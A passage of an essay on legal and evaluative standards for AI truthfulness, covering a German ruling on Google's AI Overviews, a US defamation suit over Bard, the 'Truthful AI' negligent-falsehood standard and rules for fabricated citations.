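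On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German courts had treated conventional search engines as only indirectly liable, so a search engine had to act once someone told it about an obvious violation on a page it linked to. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and therefore held Google directly liable.

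Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to check a false statement doesn't make it acceptable, just as a newspaper can't excuse a false front page by pointing to the article inside. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This answers the argument from warnings well, but the two cases differ. The Munich court found no hint in the overview that it might be unreliable, and a German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault. The order is provisional, and Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

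The court's treatment of individual claims shows where it drew the line.

| Claim about the publisher | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had connections with the other companies | Banned | The publisher provided evidence that this was false, and Google had none that it was true |
| It kept demanding payment from customers who had already paid | Banned | The claim was damaging, so Google had to support it, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough |
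| It worked with a certain debt collection company | Allowed | The claim wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publisher hadn't shown that it was false |
| It sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way | Allowed | The overview didn't state this, though readers might conclude it |

The burden of proof works rather like the threshold based on how much harm an error would do. The more a false claim would hurt its subject, the more evidence someone needs before making it.

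German law is cautious about implied meaning, as the last claim in the table shows. A court can ban an unstated claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion readers might draw. This rule is a reasonable protection for free speech, but it would allow many true answers that mislead only some readers.

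On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue a lawsuit against Google. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. Adams found that ordinary defamation law was enough to decide whether the case could proceed, but she didn't decide whether Google had defamed him.

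Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and that the chatbot's output said so. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses this as a theory for proving actual malice. Adams called the theory "sensational" but refused to dismiss it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. That output would be weak evidence alone, because a chatbot that generates false accusations of crimes can also generate a false account of its own training. Google's internal records would be much more informative.

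### Negligent falsehoods

Defamation and consumer law both require someone to look beyond the text, at a person's reputation or a customer's decision. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for AI systems that depends mainly on the statement itself. It rejects a standard based on damage because tracing a statement's effects takes a lot of work and some victims never realise they were deceived. It also rejects one based only on honesty, because it is hard to tell what a model believes and training might lead a model to believe convenient falsehoods.

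"Truthful AI" proposes a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. What counts as "unacceptably likely" depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounds.

Evaluators could judge what was feasible by putting other AI systems in the same situation. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a system that sells hats claims the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. If nearly all similar systems would give a more accurate answer or reply "I don't know", the claim is negligent. Comparing the system with others prevents a company from excusing a falsehood by deploying a weak model.

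Answering "nine planets" would be negligent today, because practically any current model could give the right number. A model trained only on books from before August 2006 would have no information about the vote on Pluto. But Evans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for information they should have given the system, so a company that released such a model as a guide to astronomy couldn't use the missing information as an excuse.

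The swap of Venus and Earth would be negligent too, so the standard alone doesn't separate minor errors from crucial ones. Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise sharply with severity. They suggest that evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and calculate how bad it is as

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

A larger a gives more weight to severe falsehoods, which keeps many slight inaccuracies from outweighing one blatant falsehood. Suppose one answer has ten slightly inaccurate claims, each scored 0.9, and another has a single claim scored 0.1. With a = 1, the total is 1.0 for the ten small errors and 0.9 for the large one. With a = 3, the totals are 0.01 and 0.729.

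Evans and colleagues define a severe falsehood as one that well-informed people would recognise as obviously far from the truth. Severity in this sense depends more on truthlikeness than on harm. "Nine billion planets" would count as worse than advice to take nine paracetamol tablets, although hardly anyone would believe the number of planets and someone might take the tablets.

The standard also allows true but misleading statements. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid these as well, but think the idea is too vague to enforce. They suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the answer misleading. A system that must avoid negligent falsehoods would then have to answer yes if it was, but this only helps users who are already suspicious.

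### Who judges what is true

A standard for truthful AI needs someone to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings might serve as precedents or training data for the next evaluator. Even honest judges could make a mistake that later systems would have to repeat.

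The main proposed safeguard is to let a system state almost any view if it is suitably cautious and makes clear what most experts think. For example, a model could argue that Pluto is a planet as long as it mentioned that the International Astronomical Union disagrees. Evaluators would also hear evidence for disputed statements, publish their reasoning and keep reviewing old decisions. On questions such as how minimum wages affect employment, they would penalise overconfidence without taking a side.

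This would protect unusual opinions, but companies might add caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues expect this to annoy users enough that they would prefer systems that don't do it. But a company facing large penalties may still add the caveats to avoid a fine.

Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues thought in 2021 that groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost every question. That is no longer a safe assumption, so evaluators will increasingly need help from AI and will have to decide which AI to trust.

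These objections are much stronger for some claims than for others. Checking whether a court case exists or how many tablets a leaflet allows doesn't require an official arbiter of truth. A standard could start with claims like these, where many of the most harmful errors occur, and leave contested questions to open argument.

### Whether any cut-off is arbitrary

Suppose we accept a system that gets 10% of its answers wrong and reject one that gets 10.1% wrong. The difference is tiny, and no fact makes 10% the right limit. The same argument applies to any other cut-off on a continuous scale, so it may seem that we shouldn't set one at all.

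The usual defence of an arbitrary line is that it can be useful because people have agreed on it. A driver at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a speed limit lets everyone know in advance what the police will enforce. A rule to "drive at a reasonable speed" would avoid the arbitrary number, but drivers and police would disagree about what it meant. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument for confidence targets, which they think can support objective grading even if the exact values are "somewhat arbitrary or even random".

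A line set by convention still has to fall within a sensible range. If we think a wrong answer does between 5 and 15 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be between about 0.83 and 0.94. The choice within this range may be arbitrary, but we have good reason to reject 0.5.

Choosing a slightly wrong threshold also does little harm. The average value of answering equals (b + c)(p − t), where t is the correct threshold. If c = 9b and a model answers with a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.9, the average loss is only 0.2b, compared with 4b at a confidence of 0.5. So the verdict matters least in cases close to the line, where it looks most arbitrary.

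The objection applies more strongly to how people use a cut-off. If a system with a score of 0.91 gets a certificate and one with 0.89 doesn't, buyers may imagine a large difference between them, and developers may stop improving once they pass. Publishing the score with the verdict and increasing penalties with the size of the failure would both help.

Some distinctions are binary. A report either exists or it doesn't, and a user who needed the number of planets either got it or didn't. The hard part in these cases is deciding whether the failure alone should determine if the text is acceptable.

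### Whether fabrication should always fail

One could fail every passage that contains anything fabricated, however little it matters, because an invented detail suggests that the system may have produced its other claims in the same way. An invented source also deprives the reader of a way to check the claim. Showing that a source doesn't exist is also usually easier than predicting how many readers it will mislead. Courts that penalise lawyers for citing invented cases don't generally ask whether those cases would have changed the result.

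However, some readers, such as a child who only wants the number of planets, don't need a source. The *Masson* ruling tolerates altered quotations if the meaning stays the same. Because fabrication is often hard to prove, checkers would fail many useful passages on suspicion alone.

Weighing expected benefit against expected harm suggests treating evidence differently from other details. Suppose a genuine citation makes an answer slightly more useful, a benefit of 0.1b, while an invented one does harm b through wasted time and misplaced trust. The model should then include a citation only if the probability that it is genuine is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A system that can search can often check easily whether a citation is genuine, and one that can't will usually lose little by leaving the citation out. A strict rule against invented citations, court cases and quotations therefore takes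 very little away from users.

A strict rule makes less sense for other unsupported details. If a model adds that a village café has blue chairs, and nobody will act on that detail, failing the whole passage seems excessive. The same kind of invented detail would matter a great deal in a witness statement.

Altered quotations that keep the speaker's meaning are the hardest case. Defamation law tolerates them because it exists to protect the speaker's reputation, but journalists and historians use quotation marks to show the exact words. They need the wording as well as the meaning, so a close paraphrase in quotation marks should count as wrong. The system can easily avoid this error by removing the marks.

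An editor who fails a passage can still keep part of it. They can delete the invented report and keep "eight", as long as someone has checked the number independently.
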